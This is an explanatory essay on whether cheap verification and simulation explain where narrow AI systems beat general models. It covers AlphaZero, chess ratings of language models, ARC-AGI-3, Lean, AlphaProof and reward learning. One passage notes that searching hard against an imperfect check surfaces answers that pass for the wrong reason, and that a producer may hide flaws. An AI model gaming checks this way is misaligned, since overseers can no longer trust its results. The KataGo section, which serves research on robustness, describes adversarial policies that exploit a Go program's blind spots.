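# Cheap verification and simulation as the line between what narrow and general AI systems have won

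## The hypothesis, and why cheap checking might favour narrow systems

A *narrow system* is an AI system built and trained for one task or one family of tasks, and it cannot take on other tasks by instruction. The software that reads postcodes in a mail-sorting office is narrow because nobody can instruct it to draft a letter. A *general model* learns from broad data, mostly text, and takes on many unrelated tasks by instruction. A chat assistant that explains a tax form, repairs a spreadsheet formula and translates a recipe is a general model.

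The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, draws the line between narrow and general systems differently. It counts models that predict the structures of diverse classes of molecules as general-purpose, because people can adapt them to a variety of tasks. Under the definition above, such a model is narrow because it only predicts molecular structures, whatever the input.

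The hypothesis concerns which kind has done better at which tasks, and it consists of two claims.

1. Cheap checks favour narrow systems. Where a computer can simulate the outcome of an attempt, or check it at little cost, as in board games and formal proofs, systems built for that one task have won.
2. Broad knowledge favours general models. Where a task draws on wide knowledge of the world, models trained on broad data have won.

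These claims can conflict. In programming, tests run in seconds, which favours a narrow system, but working out what a client meant by a vague request takes knowledge of the world, which favours a general model. Other tasks fall under neither claim, because checking takes a lot of time or resources and general knowledge is little help. So the hypothesis as it stands can't predict which kind of system will do better on every task, and its predictions depend a good deal on what counts as a check.

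### Checks, simulators and archives

A *check*, or *verification*, is any procedure for determining whether, or how well, a proposed answer meets the goal. Turning a key in a lock is a check on the key. The *checking cost* is the money and time needed to check one proposed answer, which for the key is a second or two. People often settle for a *proxy check*, which takes less time or money than the check that matters but can give a different result. For example, a twenty-minute driving test is a proxy for years of safe driving.

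A *simulator* is a program that computes what would follow from an action, such as the flight simulator in which a pilot practises landings. It is *faithful* if its results match the real process. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that most of the difficulty lies in making simulators faithful. A simulated game of chess is a real game of chess, but driving a simulated car well is a different and probably easier problem than driving on the road. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reported in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, and it needed the real miles to correct the simulated ones. A police officer directing traffic remained hard to simulate, because the simulator had to model the officer's decisions as well as the officer's body. Rocket engineers can only simulate the kinds of failure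 they already know about.

Where no faithful simulator exists, a *measurement archive* may do instead. This is a large store of past observations with known answers, collected before training began. An estate agent's file of past sale prices is a small example. Comparing a predicted price with a recorded one takes almost no effort, however much it cost to collect the records. But this only works for cases that somebody has already measured.

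A *closed task* is one whose inputs contain, in a fixed format, all the case-specific information needed to answer it. Sudoku is closed because everything is in the grid, but choosing a present for a colleague's child is not. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) formalises a related idea. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the input, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. The ratio I(X;Y)/H(Y) limits the reliability of any model, whatever its size. For arithmetic and formal proofs the ratio is 1, because the input settles the answer. It is lower for medical diagnosis, though further tests can raise it. For creative writing, part of the shortfall from 1 is permanent because readers differ about what is good.

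Majumdar calls tasks of the first sort "fully verifiable", which could be misread as meaning that their answers take little computation to check. A chess position contains everything needed to decide whether White can force a win, so the question is closed, but for most positions checking the answer completely would take too much computation to be feasible.

### Three statements about where AI succeeds

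The best-known formulations behind the first claim come from three AI researchers, and they resemble each other closely. Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, his Nobel lecture as head of Google DeepMind, gave three conditions for a suitable problem:

- a massive combinatorial search space, meaning far more possible answers than anyone could try one by one;
- a clear objective function, meaning a score to optimise against;
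- lots of data, or an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

The third condition treats an archive and a simulator as substitutes, which matters a lot for the cases outside games. Go has some 10^170 possible positions, but its rules are enough to simulate play. The laboratory that built AlphaFold had no comparable simulator for protein structure. Determining a single structure by experiment can take years, but decades of that work had left about 170,000 structures in a public database, and the training started from those. Hassabis described the common recipe as learning a model of the environment from data or simulation, then using the model to guide a search towards a high score.

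Jason Wei's version is the most sweeping. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

- objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good;
- speed: a check takes a few seconds;
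- scale: many checks can run at once;
- low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- continuous reward: the check can rank solutions and not merely pass or fail them.

Wei's explanation is that a neural network learns through many small corrections, and a fast, accurate check allows many corrections with a lot of information in each. As evidence, he points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers tend to pick benchmarks that a computer can score. Wei also observes that people can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. With an answer key, anyone can check the answer to a competition problem in a second, and with a good set of test cases, a programmer can check code without reading it line by line.

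In *Verifiability*, a post that Willison (2025) quoted that November, Karpathy argues that someone forecasting the effect of computers on jobs in the 1980s should have asked which tasks people could specify as a fixed procedure, such as bookkeeping. Today, he argues, the question is whether a system can practise the task. Practice requires an environment that is "resettable" (a new attempt can start), "efficient" (many attempts are feasible) and "rewardable" (an automatic process scores each attempt). For tasks without these features, systems have to rely on imitation, or on skills that happen to carry over from elsewhere.

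Hassabis, Wei and Karpathy each describe where AI succeeds, but none of them says that narrow systems win there. Hassabis illustrated his conditions mostly with narrow systems, but he ended the same lecture by presenting artificial general intelligence as the ultimate general-purpose tool for science. Wei writes about "AI" throughout, and his main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves algorithms by guess-and-check. Karpathy explicitly discusses the uneven progress of large language models, the general, text-trained networks behind chat assistants.

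Karpathy also lists tasks that combine "real-world knowledge, state, context and common sense" among those that lag. This doesn't contradict the second claim of the hypothesis, because he is comparing how language models perform on different tasks. A general model can be worse at common sense than at mathematics and still be far better at common sense than any narrow system.

### Who does claim that specialists win

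A few authors take a side between narrow and general systems, though mostly for reasons other than cheap checking. The most direct are Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, who favour narrow systems in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that, because resources are limited, a system that devotes all its capacity to one task should beat a system that spreads the same capacity over many. In support, they cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. They add that training on several tasks at once can hurt performance when the tasks compete for the same parameters. Their main example is AlphaFold.

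The argument doesn't support the hypothesis because it would apply to every task. If finite capacity were decisive, specialists should win at common-sense reasoning as surely as at protein folding, and there would be no dividing line to explain. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that joint training can help when tasks share an underlying structure, which is roughly the argument for general models. They also allow that a general system could match a specialist by developing specialised internal parts, which makes it hard to say what result would count against them.

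*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) makes the more limited claim that a hand-tuned specialist outperforms any general-purpose system per unit of compute on a task that is stationary, narrow and well characterised. A general model can still get better results on such a task by using more compute.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) comes closest to the first claim. It links the success of specialised systems to domains where self-play (training in which a system improves by playing games against copies of itself), synthetic data or formal verification can supervise a learner at scale. But it also credits medical models that improved through further training on medical texts, which needs no automatic check. In this account, cheap checking is one of several ways to build a good specialist.

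*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) comes closest to the second claim. Silver and Sutton credit training on huge amounts of human-made data with giving language models "a sweeping level of generality". But they describe a sequence of periods rather than a division of tasks. In TechRepublic's summary, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, AlphaGo belongs to an era of simulation, the language model GPT-3 opened an era of human data, and an era of experience comes next. Nobody in this group combines both halves of the hypothesis into one rule about which kind of system wins where, so it is better to treat the hypothesis as a conjecture assembled from parts than as an established thesis.

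### What a success costs

Why might cheap checking favour a narrow system in particular? A small model helps, with numbers invented purely for illustration. Suppose a proposal costs *g* to produce and a check costs *c*, and a share *p* of proposals is right. Reaching one success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, and every attempt costs *g* + *c*. So a success costs, on average,

(*g* + *c*) / *p*.

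Let a proposal cost one cent throughout.

| Cost of a check | Share of proposals that are right | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 | about $101 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about $10 million |
| $1,000 | 1 in 10 | about $10,000 |

A system that is wrong 9,999 times out of 10,000 is still a good tool with the cheap check, because we can test a large number of guesses. The same system is useless with the expensive check, where better first guesses would save almost all of the $10 million.

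Better guesses usually cost more, so consider a second system that charges $2 per proposal and is right 1 time in 100. With the cheap check, it costs about $200 per success, compared with $101 for the crude system. With the $1,000 check, it costs about $100,000 per success, roughly a hundredth of what the crude system costs. The two systems cost the same when a check costs roughly one cent, which is the price of the crude system's guess. A check is therefore cheap only relative to the price of a guess.

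The hypothesis follows if the crude system is a small narrow one and the system that uses more compute per guess is a large general model whose broad knowledge makes its guesses good. That is an assumption, not a result of the formula. A narrow system trained on a large archive can also make excellent first guesses, so it can do well even when few guesses can be checked.

Cheap checks also let a system raise *p* by learning from its successes, which is probably more important than the first effect. A million dollars buys about 99 million attempts with the cheap check, and if *p* starts at 1 in 10,000, about 9,900 of them should succeed. With the $1,000 check, the same money buys about 1,000 attempts, and the expected number of successes is 0.1. A system with the cheap check can therefore start with almost no knowledge and become skilled through practice, as in self-play, while one with the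 $1,000 check has to get its skill from somewhere else.

General models can practise too, which weakens the first claim. In a year-end review excerpted by Willison (2025), Karpathy described *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* as the major new stage in training language models that year. Developers reward the model for answers that pass an automatic check, typically in mathematics and programming, and the model learns problem-solving strategies as a result. If a general model starts with better guesses and can practise against the same check, the narrow system's only clear advantage on this account is its lower price per guess. We can only judge whether that is enough by looking at what each kind of system has won.

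The model also assumes that the check never errs. If the check wrongly passes 1 bad answer in 100, then 10,000 proposals from the crude guesser yield 1 right answer and about 100 wrong ones that pass, so a passing answer is almost certainly wrong. The same number of proposals from a system that is right 1 time in 10 yields 1,000 right answers and about 90 wrong ones that pass. Wei's low-noise condition therefore matters most for systems that depend on making many proposals.

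### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of this rests on an intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, while confirming a proposed pair takes a split second.

Wei acknowledges that checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years.

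*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who believe checking is easier than solving tend to be thinking of problems in NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Their belief is then close to a tautology, since it says only that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy. The post's counterexample is computer programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing such a program is trivial, but no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

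Several replies to the post object that the comparison is unfair because the program's writer can pick an easy case, while the checker must handle any case. One reply gives the example of a pile of sand that must be more than six inches tall. The builder can make it twelve inches, but a judge given a pile barely over six inches needs precise instruments. The judge can, however, ask for a taller pile, just as a buyer can refuse any program that doesn't come with an easy proof that it halts.

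That answer works well for single-answer problems, and an example from number theory shows how much difference it makes. As another reply notes, it is easy to make a number that is the product of exactly two primes, but very hard to confirm that a given large number is one. If the producer supplies the two primes with the number, the check becomes easy, as in Cook's example. How hard an answer is to check therefore depends on what the producer has to deliver with it, and also on the checker. Bowman (2026), in *Against Vibes*, expects generative models to be useful where making something is hard and verifying it is trivial, and warns that a novice often lacks the expertise to verify a complex result.

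The exchange is less comforting about goals of the form "nothing is wrong anywhere". The post's author replies that writing secure software is easier than confirming that somebody else's software is secure. The other side answers that a specific claim of a flaw is easy to confirm, if necessary by carrying out the attack. Both points seem right, but confirming each reported flaw never establishes that no flaws remain, and the problem gets worse if the producer is trying to hide one. A system that searches millions of proposals against an imperfect check creates a similar problem without any intention to deceive, because it will find some that pass for the wrong reason.

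The hypothesis can survive all this because it doesn't require checking to be easier than producing in general. The cost formula includes the resources a check uses, but it doesn't compare the difficulty of checking with the difficulty of finding. For each task where the first claim credits cheap checking with a narrow system's win, there must be an actual check that uses few resources compared with a guess, covers the goal itself, and stays accurate when a system searches hard against it. Someone also has to establish how many resources the check uses without looking at who won, because if a narrow system's win counted as evidence that the check used few resources, no case could count against the claim.

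## Board games: narrow systems with a perfect simulator

Board games are the easiest place to measure how much computation a check takes without looking at which AI systems have won, because the rules determine this in advance. A program that knows the rules of chess can tell almost instantly whether a position is checkmate. Narrow systems also had their best-known victories in board games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

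Nineteen years separated those matches, even though the rules of Go simulate Go as exactly as the rules of chess simulate chess. Deep Blue and later chess engines searched enormous numbers of positions and scored them with formulas that strong players had helped to write. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, nobody found formulas that worked for Go. Programs had to learn to judge positions, at first from records of human games (AlphaGo) and later from self-play alone (its successor, AlphaGo Zero). The exact simulator wasn't enough until researchers had a learning method that could exploit it.

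### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a loop that starts from a network with random settings.

1. **Propose.** The network reads a position and produces a probability *p* for each move, along with a number *v* between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end.
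2. **Search.** The program explores a tree of possible continuations. Each exploration follows moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, or that the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that value updates the averages along the path. During training the program does this 800 times before every move. The share of explorations that went to each move, written *π*, is an improved version of the original proposal.
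3. **Play to the end.** The program picks moves for both sides in this way until the game is over. The rules then give the result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. **Train.** The network's settings change so that *v* moves closer to *z*, and *p* moves closer to *π*. The improved network plays the next games.

Apart from a small penalty on large settings, training minimises this quantity for each position:

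(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

where the sum runs over the possible moves. Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 10% and the search then spends 480 of its 800 explorations on it. Training pushes the 10% towards 60%. If the network had estimated *v* = 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the first term is 1.44, and training lowers the estimate for similar positions. The early games are nonsense, but somebody usually wins them, so even they contain some information.

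| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 44 million | 140 million |
| Training time | about 9 hours | about 13 days |
| Search time per move in training | 40 milliseconds | 200 milliseconds |
| Opponent in the final match | Stockfish, the 2016 engine champion | AlphaGo Zero |
| Result | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | won 61% of games |

Older accounts often give smaller figures for Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the preprint by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), reported 21 million Go games in 34 hours. The journal version changed this to 140 million games in 13 days. Yamashita (2019) noticed the change in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018* and asked whether it was a typo.

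The preprint also reported a shorter chess match, in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Critics objected to playing conditions such as the fixed time of one minute per move. The 1,000-game match in the journal version allowed three hours per game plus fifteen seconds per move, and AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish. The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so nobody can say exactly how fair the contest was, but the margin was large.

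### What the exact simulator contributed

AlphaZero uses the rules to compute the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. All three computations are exact, whereas Waymo found it hard to simulate a police officer directing traffic.

Games also take little computing time to generate. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, and each chess game took the equivalent of under 4 seconds of one chip's time, while each game of Go took about 40 seconds. Nearly all of that time goes on choosing the moves. Scoring the finished game takes almost none, so in the cost formula the check is negligible relative to the guess. The whole training run was still expensive, and few laboratories had that many chips.

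AlphaZero's match against Stockfish shows that fast checking helped more by improving a system's guesses than by letting a system with crude guesses examine more positions. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions per second and AlphaZero about 60,000, yet AlphaZero won even with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. It won because it had already used the results of 44 million games to improve its guesses. Stockfish's developers later added a small neural network to their engine too.

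Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's algorithm general-purpose, and *Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first demonstration that a game program can be both general and strong. The algorithm fits that description, but the researchers trained a separate copy for each game, and the chess copy can't play Go, so each trained system is narrow. Researchers can apply the method to any task with a similarly exact check, and DeepMind later reused it for formal mathematics in AlphaProof.

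### The holes in KataGo

A program that becomes superhuman through self-play can still have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that also learned through self-play. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They don't play Go well, but they steer the game into positions where KataGo makes serious blunders. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

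In the best-known version, the attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

The rules scored every training game correctly, but self-play gave KataGo little incentive to build such rings, so training rarely corrected the network's evaluation of them. Search didn't fix the error, because it usually stops long before the end of the game and relies on the network's estimate of who is winning. That estimate is a proxy for the real result, and the attackers found positions where it is wrong.

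They found those positions with the same quick check that had trained KataGo. Defenders can use that check too, but they have had difficulty removing the weakness. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues, a team that included some of the same researchers, tried three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

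This doesn't help the case for general models, since nobody has shown that one can beat KataGo at ordinary Go. It does limit what we can conclude from a narrow system's success. KataGo is superhuman against opponents who try to play well, but experts who know its weaknesses can beat it consistently. I expect the problem to be worse in fields where the simulator is only approximate, because defenders would also have to deal with the simulator's errors.

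### How well general models play chess

Chess ratings put every player on one scale, so it would be easy to see if a general model caught up with a narrow system. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle Game Arena, a platform on which AI models play each other, held a knockout tournament for eight general models, which played through text alone, without tools. When Hassabis announced the event, he warned that the models performed "not very well". Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, including the final against xAI's Grok 4. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the platform's chess ranking.

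These contests only compare general models with one another. A hobby project, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, also includes chess engines of known strength, and it estimates ratings on the scale of the chess site Lichess. On such scales, a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91%. In November 2026 the list included these players:

| Player | Kind | Rating | Games |
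|---|---|---|---|
| Eubos | chess engine | 2357 | 64 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | general model, 2026 | 2243 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | general model, 2026 | 1996 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | general model, 2023 | 1643 | 118 |
| o3 | general model, 2025 | 1334 | 27 |
| Random mover | picks any legal move | 400 | 2,003 |

The best general model, Gemini 4 Carbon, is about 900 points above o3, which came out nineteen months earlier. The samples are small, and Gemini 4 Carbon's 95% range is 2038 to 2449, but even the bottom of that range is far above o3. Negative findings in this area therefore go out of date quickly. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models and found none could beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays like a human amateur. More than a dozen general models now rank above Maia-1100 on the hobby list.

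Stockfish is still well ahead. It isn't on the list, and Chessdom reports its 3,700 Elo without specifying the scale, so that figure can't be compared with the list's ratings. But Eubos, a far weaker engine, has won 63 of its 64 games on the list and drawn the other. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses Stockfish as the answer key for 100 positions, each with a single best move. When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, the best general model found fewer than 40% of those moves. The two best of five human players found 75% on samples of 20 positions.

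The lead may come from something inherent in narrow systems, or it may persist because nobody has tried very hard to close it. The type of network isn't the obstacle, since a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, reached grandmaster level without search after researchers trained it on positions that Stockfish had scored. Chess practice seems to matter more than general ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, outranks several much more capable recent models, and one setting of GPT-5.5 ranks just below the random mover, partly because a second illegal attempt at a move forfeits the game.

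A language model can play chess well by using what a narrow system learned through practice. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, a Princeton hybrid in which a small language model reads the output of a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, then writes a move and the reasons for it. Adding the language model made the engine's network easier to understand but weaker at chess, lowering its Elo rating from 2987 to 2697. Without the network, the language model rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games. The 514 rating probably understates what a language model of this size could learn by itself, because Queen's training had taught the model to rely on the network.

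Developers also have little commercial reason to close the gap. Stockfish is free and runs on an ordinary computer, while a game by GPT-6 Astra at high effort costs at least $1.58. A general model with permission to use tools could run Stockfish itself. So the narrow systems' lead has lasted and looks secure on price, but these results don't show how strong a general model would become with as much practice as AlphaZero had.

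### Diplomacy, where the rules cover only half the game

Diplomacy is a board game about war in Europe in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. The rules determine exactly what follows from a set of moves, but not whether Austria will believe Italy's promise or whether Italy will keep it.

Self-play is also less useful in Diplomacy than in chess, where it usually makes a program strong against people too. A Diplomacy program trained this way may develop conventions that human players don't share, which makes it hard for the program to form alliances with them.

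Meta's Cicero, described in *Science* in 2022, handled the two halves of the game separately. A planning component predicted what each player would do and chose Cicero's moves. A language model, trained on general text and then on messages from human Diplomacy games, wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 anonymous games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This is a strong result, though well short of AlphaZero's dominance.

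Cicero counts as a narrow system because it could only play Diplomacy. But it needed broad training on text for the part of the game that nobody could simulate, so it fits the hypothesis's second claim better than a simple count of narrow wins would suggest. Game Arena has since added Werewolf, a hidden-role game played entirely in conversation. Kelly reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Werewolf ranking too, although it compares language models only with each other.

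### ARC-AGI-3, where nobody can practise for long

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal by acting. The computer running each game is an exact simulator, as in chess, but the player doesn't have the rules and can't play millions of practice rounds. The scoring is also designed to penalize extra attempts, because it compares how many actions the player needs with how many humans need.

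General models have made the gains here. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes mostly from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its actions.

- With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum reasoning effort, at a cost of about $26,000.
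- With the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9% at high effort, for about $19,000.

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with the effort set to "none". Its 62.7% is the right figure for comparing models from different companies, because they all use the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. On the same harness, the rise is still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

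At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. A system that starts from random play, as AlphaZero did, would have run out of actions long before it learned anything.

This supports the idea that broad prior knowledge helps when practice is scarce, but the test favours that outcome because it rules out the long training that narrow systems depend on. ARC Prize also cautions that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real situations.

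In a separate setup where Astra could run code, it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then added the combat rules and patrol movements, and compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Astra, a general model, had written a simulator for an unfamiliar game and a narrow program to search it.

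## Mathematical proof: from narrow provers to language models

Formal proof is the part of mathematics that most resembles a board game, because its rules are exact and a computer can check whether each step follows them. A narrow system built on AlphaZero's method was the first AI to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. General models overtook it a year later, which would be unexpected if easy checking favoured narrow systems. In 2026, language models helped to settle problems that had been open for decades.

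### What Lean checks

*Lean* is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a mathematical proof that a computer checks step by step. It grew out of a debugging program by the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura, who released Lean in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

A Lean file states a theorem and then proves it, usually through a series of *tactics*, which are commands that finish the current goal or replace it with simpler ones. For example, if the goal is to prove that a formula holds for every whole number, the induction tactic replaces it with two goals, proving the formula for 0 and proving that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The proof is complete when no goals remain. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier theorems, many of which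 come from a shared library called *Mathlib*.

Suppose a proof takes 20 tactics, with only six plausible choices at each step. There are about 3.7 million billion possible sequences, most of which lead nowhere, but checking a finished proof means following only one. Checking also takes much less work than searching when proofs are enormous. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives its length as 17 million lines. Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's general model, worked on the proof for roughly six weeks, and two independent checking programs then accepted it in about 3 and 28 minutes, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

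Those minutes leave out the work of writing the proof in Lean, which used to be by far the slowest part of the check. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a working week. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn estimates that a one-page textbook proof takes several days or even weeks. The time needed for research proofs is even harder to predict. When Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check one of his theorems, they took six months to formalise an eight-page proof at its core. The argument connecting that core to Scholze's theorem was only about ten lines long, but it took them more than another year, as Buzzard (2025) recalls on a Lean forum.

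A computer could easily check a proof only if it was already written in Lean rather than ordinary language, so the first successful provers worked in Lean from the start.

### How AlphaProof learned to prove

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, is narrow because it produces only Lean proofs. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system learned by proving millions of statements.

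AlphaProof first needed formal statements to prove, because people had written few problems in Lean. The team trained a version of Gemini, Google's general model, to translate problems from ordinary language. According to *Alphaproof and the IMO*, a set of course slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, about a million problems became some 80 million formal statements, including many variations. Some translations must have been wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still an exact statement, and Lean can check a proof of it. AlphaProof also tried to disprove statements in half of its training attempts, so it could learn from false ones.

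The prover is a language model with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. After general pre-training, the team trained it on 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. It suggests six tactics for the current goals, Lean runs them and returns the new goals, and an AlphaZero-style tree search selects which of these to pursue. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, which favours short proofs.

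A chess player needs only one good move, but a proof by induction fails unless both of its parts succeed. AlphaProof therefore values such a branch by its hardest part, as *AlphaProof Paper* (domrigby, 2025) explains. Otherwise the search could waste time finishing the easy half of a proof whose other half is hopeless.

When Lean verifies a complete proof, its steps become training examples that make the network more likely to suggest similar steps in similar situations. According to Hubert and colleagues, AlphaProof began with 250 search steps per statement and raised that budget by 17% after each failure, up to 16,000. It almost stopped practicing on statements it could already prove reliably.

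The resulting proofs can be very short. One Olympiad problem from 2020 takes four positive numbers *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

(*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*) · *a*ᵃ · *b*ᵇ · *c*ᶜ · *d*ᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof's proof has two commands. The first applies a standard inequality between averages, which shows that the product of powers is at most *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*². The second gives hints to one of Lean's automatic tactics, which finishes the algebra. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the right inequality and hints.

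For hard problems AlphaProof has a further stage, which trains the network on the problem at hand. The system generates a large number of variants, such as simpler cases and related statements, and practises on them with the same loop. Proving the easier variants can teach it enough to prove the original. Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on past Olympiad problems written in Lean, with the computing budget given as time on one of Google's AI chips:

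| Budget per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 days, training on variants | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 days, training on variants | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computing as the first. The extra computing nearly doubles the result in number theory, but AlphaProof still fails on four out of five problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. A likely explanation is that many combinatorics problems need an unusual construction, and a search that rarely proposes one has no success to learn from. Verification can't explain the difference, because Lean checks combinatorics proofs as exactly as algebra proofs.

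### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

Google DeepMind used AlphaProof alongside AlphaGeometry 2 on the 2024 Olympiad problems. In AlphaGeometry 2, a language model suggests points or lines to add to a diagram, and a program deduces what follows by fixed rules. The company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the two systems solved four of the six problems, but neither of the two in combinatorics. AlphaProof solved two in algebra and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds.

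The systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, but they had advantages that no contestant has. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours.

Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo* suggested that the formal check might make AlphaProof easier to scale up than language models that reason in words, and that AlphaProof could surprise people at the next Olympiad. Instead, the surprise came from experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which each solved five of the six problems in July 2025, as The Independent's *DeepMind and OpenAI just won gold* (2025) reports. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, and OpenAI said that its model had no tools or internet access. The organisers confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 points,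 while OpenAI, which hadn't entered officially, announced its own result.

Google DeepMind's winner was Gemini Deep Think, a version of its general language model, which overtook the leading narrow prover, built by the same laboratory. Human graders had to read the proofs because nobody had put them into Lean. Checking them therefore took more work than checking AlphaProof's, so the models needed much better first guesses.

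### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a language model on tasks whose results can be checked automatically. Developers vary the details, but a common version works like this.

1. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes several attempts, each with its reasoning.
2. A program compares each final answer with the key and gives a reward *r* of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
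3. The program subtracts the average reward of the group from each attempt's reward. The difference, *A*, shows whether the attempt did better or worse than usual.
4. Training changes the model's settings to increase Σ *A* log *P*, where *P* is the probability that the model gives to an attempt.

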